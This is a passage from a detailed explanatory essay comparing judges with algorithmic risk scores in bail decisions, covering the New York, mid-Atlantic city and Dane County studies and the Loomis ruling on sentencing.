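The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between November 2008 and November 2013 whose cases required a release decision. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed court. New York law lets judges consider only the risk of missing court, so the researchers trained their program to predict that risk from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age. The program builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The researchers trained it on some of the cases and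 tested it on others.

Judges' decisions matched the program's ratings for most low-risk defendants but differed for many of the riskiest. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants in the 1% rated most likely to miss court, and 56.3% of those released missed it.

A judge who releases defendants with a high predicted risk may have misjudged them, or she may think jail is so harmful that even a high risk doesn't justify it. To distinguish these explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges working in the same courthouses in the same months. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter group had ranked defendants as the program did, the extra people they jailed would all have come from the riskiest 12% of the caseload. Only a third of them did, and the rest came from across the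 risk range, including people with a very low predicted risk.

The extra jailing reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Jailing the same number of people in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1%. This is the study's most reliable result because the calculation only simulates jailing more people, which doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that lenient judges were not unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants by signs the data don't record. If they had been, the people they released would have behaved better than their records suggested. To check this, the researchers trained a program only on defendants whom lenient judges had released and used it to predict the behavior of those whom stricter judges had released. The predictions were about right.

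The study's most famous result comes from a more ambitious simulation. The researchers ranked all defendants by predicted risk and released those with the lowest risk first until they matched the judges' release rate. In the simulation, missed court dates fell by 24.7%, from 11.3 to about 8.5 per 100 defendants. Alternatively, the city could have kept the same number of missed dates with 41.9% fewer people in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the 24.7% as a fall in crime, but in their New York analysis "crime" means missed court dates. Re-arrests fell by 11.1%.

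This simulation releases people whom judges had jailed, so it needs an estimate of how they would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues gave each of them the average outcome of released defendants with similar records. They use a stylized example to show how this estimate can go wrong. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos but the program can't, the tattoos predict misconduct, and judges never release a young man who has one. The data on released defendants then include only young men without tattoos, so the program wrongly treats all young men as equally safe.

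"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" tested how much of the algorithm's estimated gain could disappear if judges noticed signs of risk that the algorithm could not see. It assumed that the most lenient judges had used these signs perfectly, so that everyone they would have jailed was certain to miss court. Even then, 58.3% of the gain remained, a fall in missed court dates of about 14%. Most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people whom the judges had released, and their outcomes are on record.

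The program's sophistication accounts for only part of the result, since an ordinary regression on the same data also did better than the judges. The program's gain was about a quarter larger than the regression's. The pattern also held outside New York. In the same kind of simulation with 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, misconduct fell by 18.8% with no change in the release rate.

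### Aims that the simulation leaves out

A judge who seems bad at predicting missed court dates may have other aims. She may mainly want to prevent violence, although New York law bars judges from considering that risk, or to avoid jailing too many Black and Hispanic defendants. The simulation would then count her decisions as mistakes even when they served those aims.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared the program with judges on violent crime and race. Ranking defendants only by their risk of missing court also reduced re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%, because the same people tend to be at high risk of both. Training the program on those violent crimes instead reduced them by 57.3% and still reduced missed court dates. Minority groups made up 88.9% of the people judges jailed and 90.1% of those the program would have jailed, although it had no information on race. The researchers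 report that a version designed to reduce the disparity could do so and still prevent misconduct.

Other aims are harder to rule out. A judge may release a mother of three with a long list of missed court dates because her children would go into foster care. Detention harms her more than it harms a single man with the same record, but the simulation's only outcome is whether a defendant misses a hearing, so her release counts as an error if she misses one. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law there gives judges a narrow task, though judges may not keep to it. They warn against drawing the same conclusion about sentencing, where punishment and deterrence also matter.

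The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a more cautious test. It allows for a judge having her own aims and some information that the data lack, and checks whether she could have made the same decisions if she predicted risk accurately from the facts on record. If not, she must be predicting badly. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied this method to the New York data that Kleinberg and colleagues had used. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's published estimate that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

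Rambachan's figure is far less damning than the result of the simulation, in which the program beat each of the 25 judges with the most cases. The two are compatible because Rambachan's figure is a minimum, counting only judges whose decisions no allowed combination of aims and private information can explain. The other judges may be predicting well but pursuing different aims, or predicting badly in a way the test cannot detect.

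A bigger limitation here is that the New York study isn't about overrides, because no judge received the program's advice. The judges did have a six-item checklist from a local nonprofit, covering things like whether the defendant had a phone and a job, so the simulation compares the program with judges who already had some help. It also assumes judges would follow every recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues say the real gain could be smaller if judges overrode the program badly and larger if they overrode it well.

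"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" does give one reason to expect bad overrides. The study trained a second program to predict whether a judge would release a given defendant. The program acted as a sort of average judge who considers only the recorded facts, and it did better than the real judges by a wide margin. When judges departed from their own habits, because of mood, a defendant's appearance or something else, they mostly made worse decisions. If they depart from a tool's advice in the same way, most of their overrides would probably do harm.

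### The same release rate

Angelova and colleagues tested this with judges who did receive advice. As the first section explained, they compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. The detailed figures below come from their 2023 working paper, which has the same headline findings as the article published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025.

A made-up example shows why the release rate has to match. Suppose every judge gets 100 defendants. The tool gives 60 of them a low score, and 10% of these would misbehave if released. It gives 20 a middle score, with a risk of 20%, and 20 a high score, with a risk of 30%.

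| Who decides | Whom they release | Cases of misconduct | Rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | The 60 with low scores | 6 | 10% |
| Tool, releasing 60 | The same 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Judge B | 50 low, 10 middle, 20 high | 13 | 16.3% |
| Judge C | 60 low, 10 middle, 10 high, chosen with private information | 8 | 10% |
| Tool, releasing 80 | 60 low, 20 middle | 10 | 12.5% |
| Lottery, releasing 80 | 48 low, 16 middle, 16 high | 12.8 | 16% |

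If the city's tool recommends releasing 80 people, judge A overrides many of its recommendations. The people she releases commit less misconduct than those 80 would, but only because she is stricter. If the tool released as many people as she does, it would do equally well. Judge C is much better at choosing whom to release. She used information the score leaves out to find the safer half of the middle- and high-risk groups, so she released 20 more people than judge A with the same 10% misconduct rate.

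Judge B does worse than she would by releasing people at random. Random release gives an expected misconduct rate of 16% at any release rate, the same as a judge with no ability to tell defendants apart would achieve. A judge can do worse than that only if the people she jails are, on average, safer than the ones she releases.

To apply this to real judges, the researchers had to know how often defendants would misbehave if the tool's choices were followed exactly, including those whom judges had jailed. They estimated this with the lenient-judge method. For defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, fitted a line through the points, and took the misconduct rate on that line at a release rate of 100%. Repeating this for a series of scores gave them the tool's misconduct rate at each release rate.

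Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) developed closely related tools in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* to measure whether risk scores discriminate by race, which also depends on the missing outcomes of people in jail.

### Ninety percent of judges

The study covers 62 judges, who together overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations. They did take the advice into account, since release rates fell by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

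On average, defendants' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under judges' decisions than under the tool's at the same release rates. The standard error is 0.5 points, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so the average difference is clearly above zero by the usual standards.

By a rough calculation from the study's figures, the city would have had less misconduct and slightly fewer people in jail if judges had followed every recommendation. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved, or 13.2 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have released about 84.5%, with an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% among those released, or 11.7 cases per 100 defendants.

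Judges varied widely around this average. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of them did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than a lottery with the same release rate. Even among judges with similar release rates, defendants' misconduct rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for a judge near the bad end of the range than for one near the good end.

Luck can't explain all of this. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and looked at the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half. A judge whose estimated misconduct rate was one point worse than the tool's in the first half was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second.

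Some of the evidence requires no extrapolation. The judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, but misconduct rates among the people they released did not rise with release rates. They should have risen if strict judges were jailing the riskiest defendants, because lenient judges would have been releasing riskier people. The extra people whom strict judges jailed seem to have been about as risky as everybody else, much as in New York.

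Angelova and colleagues also estimate that if the city had released everyone, the misconduct rate would have been 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% under the judges' decisions. About 1,950 more people a year would have gone home, and they value the recovered earnings and government benefits at $58 million. The 14.7% is a share of a larger group of released people, so the number of misconduct cases would still have risen, from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants. Whether releasing everyone is worth the added misconduct depends on how much harm jail does, which misconduct rates don't measure.

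### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues could not confidently identify which judges belonged to the top 10%, because the estimate for each judge is too noisy. They instead put judges in the better group if their estimated probability of doing worse than the tool was below 90%. This is a generous standard, since a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse than the tool would qualify. Still, at the same release rate, the better group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the tool's, and the other group's was 3.5 points higher.

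The better judges overrode the score about as often as the other judges, at the same parts of the score range and for defendants with similar records. Both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant on probation or parole than the score alone would suggest. Years of experience, sex, race, political party and past work as a prosecutor made no detectable difference either. In hiring, by contrast, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (cited by Angelova and colleagues) found that managers who more often overrode a tool ended up with worse employees.

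The researchers then repeated the imitation exercise from New York, training a program to predict each group's decisions from the facts that the tool used. The two imitations performed almost equally well, and both did slightly worse than the tool. The judges in the better group outperformed their imitation, while the others did worse than theirs. So the difference between the groups' results came from how they used information that the tool did not use. This is the closest thing in the study to a direct test of whether human judgment adds something to a score, and the result depended on the judge.

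Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so the researchers could look for that information in the reports. One report describes a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. The tool recommended releasing him with in-person check-ins, but the pretrial officer recommended detention, citing a threat to others, signs of mental illness, and an open case on similar charges.

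The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more likely to release people whom the officer had flagged with aggravating factors, which did predict it. These habits explain only a small part of the gap. About 1.0 of the weaker group's 3.5 extra points came from predictable use of the recorded facts, including those in the report. The researchers found no pattern in the rest, which they call noise.

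The two groups also set different conditions for similar defendants.

| Condition | Better judges compared with the others | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Money bail | 9.9 points less often | 5.0 |
| Pretrial supervision | 12.8 points more often | 5.8 |
| Drug and alcohol conditions | 9.3 points more often | 3.2 |
| No contact with the victim | 7.2 points more often | 2.5 |
| Mental health conditions | 1.3 points more often | 1.1 |

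Angelova and colleagues read the first row as a sign of bad prediction. A judge who sets money bail has to guess what the defendant can afford, because the report doesn't cover his finances. If she guesses badly, a high-risk defendant with savings can go free while a low-risk defendant without savings stays in jail.

The other rows suggest a different explanation, which the study doesn't rule out. Drug treatment and supervision may make defendants safer after release. If so, some of the better judges' advantage comes from this effect, and the comparison would count it as skill at choosing whom to release. It would still be a good reason to let these judges override the tool, but teaching other judges to predict better would not reproduce this part of the advantage.

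The researchers examined judges' decisions after a hearing for a defendant arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while out awaiting trial. The judge at that hearing had usually not been the one who released the defendant, and the case provided almost no information about the next defendant. Release rates still fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. The drop was 5.6 points for the weaker judges, with no change for the better judges. It was 10 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 for white defendants, the latter too small to distinguish from zero.

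Most of the drop in releases came from harsh overrides. Misconduct among the people whom judges did release fell by only 0.1 points, so the extra detention seems to have achieved little. But that estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a useful reduction is still possible. The drop in releases is more convincing than most of the evidence about why judges differ, because it comes from comparing the same judges before and after a chance event. The evidence for a difference between the two groups of judges is weaker, because each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points.

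A background in law enforcement was the only personal characteristic linked to judges' performance. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The standard error is 11.8, so the result is barely statistically significant, and the researchers tested several other characteristics, so one such result could easily turn up by chance. Inquest describes a study of nearly 70,000 New York arraignments in which judges who had been police officers or prosecutors were about 4 percent more likely to order detention. That is evidence that they are stricter, but a strict judge may still rank defendants well.

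Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about how they decide on money bail. The better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. Judges' answers about race may not reflect what they do, and only 28 responded, but the reported differences match those in the court records.

### How much the result can bear

The comparison depends on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of these misbehaved. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if released, which implies a rate of only about 9% among those jailed. Oddly, this would mean the judges jailed people who were on average much safer than the ones they released, even though defendants who received harsh overrides had longer criminal records than other low-risk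 defendants.

The people judges jail may be less risky than the people they release, because money bail keeps poor people in jail whether or not they are dangerous, and judges may pay too much attention to the charge. But the implied risk for those in jail is very sensitive to the estimated rate for all defendants. The researchers' alternative method, which fits a more flexible curve through the judges, puts that rate at 13.5%, which would mean a risk of about 2% for those in jail. That is hard to believe. If the true rate were one standard error above the main estimate, at 15.7%, the people in jail would be almost as risky as the people released. At two standard errors above, they would be riskier, and the judges would be doing better than a lottery.

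The evidence that most judges do worse than a lottery is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they do worse than the tool. The study also estimates the first share less precisely, at 69% of judges with a standard error of 14.1, compared with 90% and a standard error of 6.1 for the tool.

The comparison with the tool gave similar results when the researchers changed the method. In one check, they extended the line only to the release rate of the most lenient judge at each score, then made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. The researchers had little to assume, because at the lower scores at least one judge usually released everyone.

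The 90% is an estimate for the judges as a group, and it can't be used to identify which 56 judges did worse than the tool. The share of judges whose raw misconduct rate was above the tool's is substantially lower. The estimate is higher because it corrects for noise in each judge's figures, which pulls extreme results toward the average. Since the average judge did worse than the tool, many judges who looked slightly better than the tool are estimated to be worse after the correction. A second correction method gave 92%. The standard error is 6.1 percentage points, so the share of judges who do better than the tool could be around 20% or close to zero.

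Judges' unstated aims are less of a problem here than in New York, partly because judges in this city must by law consider both missed court dates and new arrests. Most judges still did worse than the score when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse.

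The study also compared judges with the tool within groups of defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. If a judge deliberately goes easy on the young, as many sentencing judges do, she will rank young and old defendants differently from the tool, but this shouldn't make her ranking less accurate among the young alone. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool. Racial fairness doesn't explain the result either, since the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release between defendants with the same risk.

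These checks can't detect an aim that affects decisions in every group, such as keeping people who care for children out of jail. A judge with this aim will release some risky parents and look like a poor predictor at every age and for every charge. Because the law in this city forbids her from pursuing this aim, the comparison still measures how well she follows the law, but it would be a mistake to attribute the result to bad prediction.

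A final doubt is whether the result applies to other courts. In this city, prosecutors almost never attended bail hearings, public defenders said little, and judges generally asked the defendant no questions. A judge would often not have heard about a defendant's new job or sick mother. Judges who learn little beyond the information the tool already uses have few good reasons to override it. They may learn more in a court where both sides argue the case, which is one reason the results of the randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, need not match this study's.

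The tool was also hard for judges to improve on. The city built it from data on its own defendants and updated it several times, and a modern machine-learning program trained on the same inputs reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 points. A score borrowed from elsewhere may rank a county's defendants less accurately, which would leave its judges more errors to correct.

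## Judge, score or both: the randomized trial in Dane County

Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the tool's advice, so the study there can't show whether they would have decided better or worse without it. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this by giving judges the advice at a random half of first hearings and withholding it at the other half.

### A printout for half of the hearings

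Dane County, which includes the state capital, Madison, had about 542,000 residents in 2018. Its officials took up the PSA partly because they worried about racial disparities. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, cite campaigners' figures suggesting that Black people made up 48% of the county's prisoners but 5 to 6% of its residents.

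The county worked with the Access to Justice Lab, a group at Harvard Law School that runs randomized experiments in courts. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a process like a coin flip decided whether the commissioner would get a printout of the defendant's PSA scores and the recommendation. When the commissioner got one, the lawyers on both sides could see it too. The trial covered only people who were still in custody at their first hearing. This left out many people charged with misdemeanors, who could go home before the hearing by paying a standard amount from a statewide list.

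Around the same time, Dane County also shortened the wait between arrest and hearing, sent more text-message reminders of court dates, and used citations instead of arrests more often. A comparison of the years before and after the PSA would have mixed the effects of these changes with the effect of the PSA. In the trial, the changes affected both groups equally.

The design had two weak points. A commissioner who reads printouts for half of his cases may learn what the tool tends to recommend and apply it to the other half, which would make the two halves more alike. The design also depends on the printout affecting a defendant only through the commissioner's decision, so the defendant shouldn't know about it. But at Eddie Armstrong's hearing in May 2018, the commissioner said in front of him that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", according to Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms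 Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*. This problem is probably minor, because the remark seems unlikely to have changed whether Armstrong came to court.

### Small changes in bail, none in arrests

Danser and colleagues found in their January 2024 final report that the printout moved decisions modestly toward the recommendations. People with high scores got cash bail more often, and people with low scores got it less often. The report includes figures for defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest.

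| Decision at a new-arrest score of 5 | With printout | Without printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

Most people who lost a signature bond therefore got a fairly small cash bail. In the first year of the trial, Greiner and colleagues also found that the type and amount of bail varied less among cases with a printout. This effect was stronger than the shift toward the recommendations.

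Outcomes afterward were similar in the two halves. About 28% of defendants in the printout half had a new arrest before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other half. Violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also showed no statistically significant differences. Danser and colleagues conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect", which is a little too strong. The trial seems to have enrolled roughly 4,700 cases, and in a sample that size chance alone can easily produce a gap of two percentage points, so a small benefit or harm is still possible.

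Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the score sorted risk poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before trial, those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. If commissioners kept the riskiest high scorers in jail throughout, for reasons the score doesn't cover, the high scorers in this comparison would look safer than high scorers as a group. But a signature bond was the most common decision, so this probably explains only part of why the difference was so small.

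The PSA has sorted people by risk better elsewhere. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research*, a summary by the tool's promoters, reports that in New Jersey 9% of people with the lowest new-arrest score were charged with a new offense before trial, against 53% of those with the highest. In Harris County, Texas, where some of the same Harvard researchers checked the tool, 10.2% of people with the violence flag were arrested for a violent offense, against 3.6% of those without it.

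Results were weaker in other counties. A common measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest scored higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. This measure was 0.65 in Fulton County, Georgia, and 0.61 in Pierce County, Washington. A judge with some useful private information could plausibly match those figures.

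The other explanation is that bail hardly affects behavior. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. For defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, the printout moved 13 in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 respond to bail, the change prevents less than one arrest per 100 defendants, an effect too small for the trial to detect.

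The 5% figure is less certain than the comparison between the two halves. Nobody can see how the same person behaves under both decisions, so the estimate needs statistical assumptions that the coin flip doesn't guarantee. It also matters which of the two explanations is right, because a better score might help if the score was the problem, but no score would help if bail was. In that case, a commissioner's overrides in either direction would also have made little difference to crime, though they would still have mattered to the people who had to find the money for bail.

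### Errors with and without the advice

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses the trial to study errors as well as outcomes. It analyzes 1,891 first arrests from the interim data, about 40% of the cases enrolled. It defines a false positive as cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond, and a false negative as a signature bond followed by a new arrest.

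Researchers can count false negatives directly, but the selective labels problem keeps them from counting false positives. The coin flip still lets them measure how much the number of false positives changes when the judge sees the advice.

Let N be the share of people who would have no new arrest on a signature bond. Because chance decided which cases got a printout, N should be the same in both halves. In each half, N is made up of people who got a signature bond and had no new arrest (true negatives, or TN) and people who got cash bail needlessly (false positives, or FP). With 0 for the half without the printout and 1 for the half with it,

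TN₀ + FP₀ = TN₁ + FP₁

and so

FP₁ − FP₀ = TN₀ − TN₁

Researchers can count the correct signature bonds in both arms of the trial. If their share is one point higher in one arm, the share of needless cash bail must be one point lower in that arm, even though nobody can identify the people who were spared it.

Imai (2025), in a talk also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, gave the counts for the same 1,891 cases.

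| | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bonds | 705 | 705 |
| Signature bonds followed by a new arrest | 211 (22.4% of cases) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bonds with no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |

The share of false negatives fell by 1.1 percentage points. The share of correct signature bonds rose by 0.7 points, so false positives fell by the same amount. Total errors fell by about 1.7 points. The usual formula gives a 95% interval from 9 points fewer errors to 5.5 points more, so the true change could easily be zero. This calculation is rough, because new arrests are 28% of cases in Imai's counts but 25% in the published article.

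Ben-Michael and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more elaborate method that accounts for defendants' records. They found that neither kind of error changed significantly, overall or among white, non-white, male or female defendants. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but on these counts a modest improvement or harm would have gone undetected.

There were 705 signature bonds in each half of the trial. The printout changed who had to pay but not how many people did, which helps explain why the number of days in jail didn't change either.

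The tool's recommendation is known for every case, including those in which the judge didn't see it. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases without the printout and in 24.5% with it. Only the second figure is an override rate, because without the printout the judge had no advice to reject. The difference of 5.6 points has a standard error of 2.0, so the advice influenced the judge, but it removed less than a fifth of the disagreement.

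When the judge had the printout, she or he gave a signature bond to 48% of the people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and required cash from 11% of those for whom it recommended a signature bond. Both rates are close to those in the mid-Atlantic city. But Dane County's overall override rate was higher (24.5% against 18%), because its tool recommended cash bail for 35% of defendants, more than twice the share who received a harsh recommendation in the other city.

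Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked at cases where the tool recommended cash bail. A judge who used this advice well would switch from a signature bond to cash bail only when the signature bond would have ended in an arrest. The researchers found no clear sign that judges did this.

### The score on its own

No defendant in the trial had bail decided by the score alone, so researchers can only work out a range for how well it would have done. Where the judge and the tool agreed, they would have made the same errors, so their performance can differ only in the cases where they disagreed. There were 284 such cases in the half of the trial where the judge did not get the printout.

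In 195 of these cases, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond. Researchers know what these people did after the judge's decision. Suppose 58 of them (30%) had a new arrest, the same rate as for all signature bonds in that half. The tool would have been right about those 58 and wrong about the other 137.

In the other 89 cases, the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash. Nobody knows which of these people would have had a new arrest on a signature bond. The judge was wrong about those who would not have and the tool was wrong about the rest, so either could have made anywhere from 0 to 89 errors.

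The tool therefore produces 137 false positives in these cases, and the judge produces at most 89. Whatever the missing outcomes are, the tool requires cash needlessly from at least 48 more people than the judge does. The comparison of false negatives is inconclusive, because the judge has 58 and the tool has between 0 and 89.

Ben-Michael and colleagues could narrow these ranges a little by using the other half of the trial. With the printout, the judge gave signature bonds to 89% of the people for whom the tool recommended them, compared with 85% without it, so fewer outcomes were missing. Since the two halves are alike apart from the printout, what researchers learn about such people in one half applies to the other.

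Which decision-maker does better overall depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a new arrest. The next table continues the example with the extra harm if the tool had decided all 943 cases alone, counting one new arrest as one unit of harm. A negative number means the tool would have done less harm than the judge.

| Harm of one needless cash bail | Extra harm with the tool alone |
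|---|---|
| Half of a new arrest | −34 to +100 |
| Equal to a new arrest | −10 to +168 |
| Twice a new arrest | +38 to +305 |
| Five times a new arrest | +182 to +716 |

At the first two ratios, the data can't settle the question. At the last two, the judge is better whatever the missing outcomes were.

In the real data, after allowing for chance, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly better than the tool when a needless cash bail is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a new arrest. Below that ratio the result is ambiguous, and the tool was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. In a longer preprint, also titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gave thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent arrests. The threshold for violent arrests is so low because only 5% of defendants had one,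 so almost any cash bail is needless by that standard.

People will disagree about whether 1.78 is a high bar. A defendant with savings may put up a few hundred dollars for a needless cash bail and get it back, while one without savings may lose his job. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad can't conclude from the new-arrest data that the judge did better than the tool overall. According to the article's abstract, replacing the judge with the score gives worse results, but the firm finding is only that the score would have needlessly required cash bail from more people.

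The published version keeps one finding about race. For non-white defendants, the tool alone would have made significantly more total errors than the judge, even with both types of error counted equally. The results for white defendants and for women are ambiguous. This doesn't establish that the tool is less accurate for non-white defendants than for white ones, because a clear result in one group and an unclear one in another may differ only by chance. Although the PSA doesn't use race as an input, always following it in this county would have led to more needless cash bail for non-white defendants than the judge imposed.

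The researchers also tested Llama 3, an open large language model that Meta released in 2024. They prompted it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts that the PSA uses, and told it to weigh needless jail against the three risks. It had to answer 0 for release or 1 for cash bail and explain its choice. Its answers would have produced substantially more needless cash bail in every group than the judge's decisions, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. This result is weak evidence about language models in general, because the prompt included no data on how often such defendants are arrested again and no ratio between the two harms, and newer models might answer differently.

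Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for a rule that would give the judge advice only where it helps. The best simple rule they found provides the PSA only when the violence flag is on and the scores for missed court and new arrest are both fairly high. It would lower the error rate by just one percentage point compared with never providing the PSA.

Their standard of error probably favors the tool, because it counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have had a new arrest on a signature bond, even if he would have had one on cash bail too. In Imai's counts for the half without the printout, 53 of the 238 people who got cash bail (22%) had a new arrest anyway. If bail prevents a new arrest for only about 5% of people, most of the "correct" cash bail decisions prevented nothing. A tool that recommends cash bail more often than the judge gets more credit for such decisions, so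 it would probably look worse under a standard that counted only prevented arrests.

### Why the two bail studies disagree

Angelova and colleagues found that about 90% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool. In Dane County, the tool did no better than the judge, and worse by some measures. The results conflict partly because the studies make different comparisons.

The Dane County researchers tested the tool's own recommendations, including the cutoff that local officials set between a signature bond and cash bail. Without the printout, the judge required cash from 238 people, and the tool would have required it from 344. Most people in the study had no new arrest, so requiring cash from 106 more of them was bound to produce more needless bail unless the tool ranked people extremely well. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing each judge with the tool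 at the judge's own release rate. In Dane County, that would mean checking whether the 238 people with the highest scores were riskier than the 238 the judge picked. The published article doesn't make this comparison, so the PSA might rank defendants as well as the judge does and still do worse because its cutoff is too strict.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the mid-Atlantic tool did better than the judges there even with its own cutoff. That cutoff was about as lenient as the judges, and the score, built from local records, was probably better than the PSA, which was designed to work anywhere in the United States. If the PSA hardly separated people who would miss court from people who wouldn't, as Danser and colleagues suspect, a judge in Dane County had more of the tool's errors to correct.

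The judge may also have had more information for correcting the algorithm's recommendations. Imai notes that a judge in Dane County may have a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and hear from the defense lawyer about the defendant's family and job. The mid-Atlantic judges heard much less from lawyers.

The Dane County result also rests on very few decision-makers, while the mid-Atlantic study covered 62 judges of widely varying skill. Ben-Michael and colleagues say the same judge made the decisions in both halves of their data, though the final report refers to commissioners in the plural. We would see the Dane County result if the commissioner were as good as the best tenth of judges elsewhere, or if the commissioner were average and the tool poor, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

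Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results to illustrate their method, not as the trial's final analysis. The 2024 report, which covers the whole trial, confirms that the printout made little difference. Its published summary doesn't compare the judge with the score alone, so that comparison still depends on the interim cases.

The two studies conflict less on whether advice helps judges. The mid-Atlantic judges mostly did worse than they would have by following the good advice they received. In Dane County, where the advice was of doubtful quality, the judge followed it a little more often than chance and habit would explain and made about as many errors as before. Neither study found that advice reliably improved any judge's decisions, though only the trial could have shown this directly.

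More evidence will have to come from other places, because Dane County no longer has a comparison group without the PSA printout. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020, four years before the final report. The Harvard team was working on evaluations elsewhere, including in two Iowa counties described by Griffin, Greiner and colleagues (2018) in *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment*. One of them, Polk County, began testing the PSA in January 2018. In 2024 Danser and colleagues were still examining whether their two explanations hold in their other randomized studies, and the combined results don't yet seem to have appeared.

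## Departures that serve another aim: risk scores in sentencing

In the mid-Atlantic city's bail court, the law lets a judge weigh only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, so she exceeds it if she releases a high-risk defendant out of pity. At sentencing, leniency out of pity may be lawful. A judge can punish a man because he deserves it or to deter others, and she can go easy on him because he is young or sorry. She can also lock him up because he will probably offend again, which is the only one of these considerations that a risk score covers.

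Overrides are harder to evaluate when judges have aims other than preventing crime. Suppose a score puts a 20-year-old thief in the high-risk group, the judge gives him probation, and he steals again within a year. If the judge expected him to stay out of trouble, she predicted badly. If she expected another theft but thought prison too harsh for someone his age, her prediction was right and she accepted that he would steal again. The court record is the same in both cases. Garrett and Monahan also distinguish sentencing from pretrial decisions in *Judging Risk*, noting that retribution is arguably a proper concern at sentencing but not before a conviction.

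### What a judge may do with a score

The Wisconsin Supreme Court limited the use of risk scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after police linked the car to a shooting. His presentence report included high scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula the company kept secret.

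The court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use such scores. A Wisconsin judge may consult one when deciding whether a low-risk person bound for prison could enter an alternative program instead, whether someone can live safely under supervision, and what conditions to set. The judge may not use it to decide whether to incarcerate someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that would justify the sentence on their own. Every report with a score must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies question how the tool classifies minority offenders.

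Under these rules, a judge can never justify a sentence by the score alone, so the law requires that judges be free to override it. The distinction between diversion and incarceration is awkward in practice, because refusing to divert someone from prison is also a decision to incarcerate him. Other courts have been less detailed. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *Online Appendix*, quote the Iowa Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Headley* (2019) that risk assessments provide "pertinent information that a sentencing judge may consider."

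### Virginia's two worksheets

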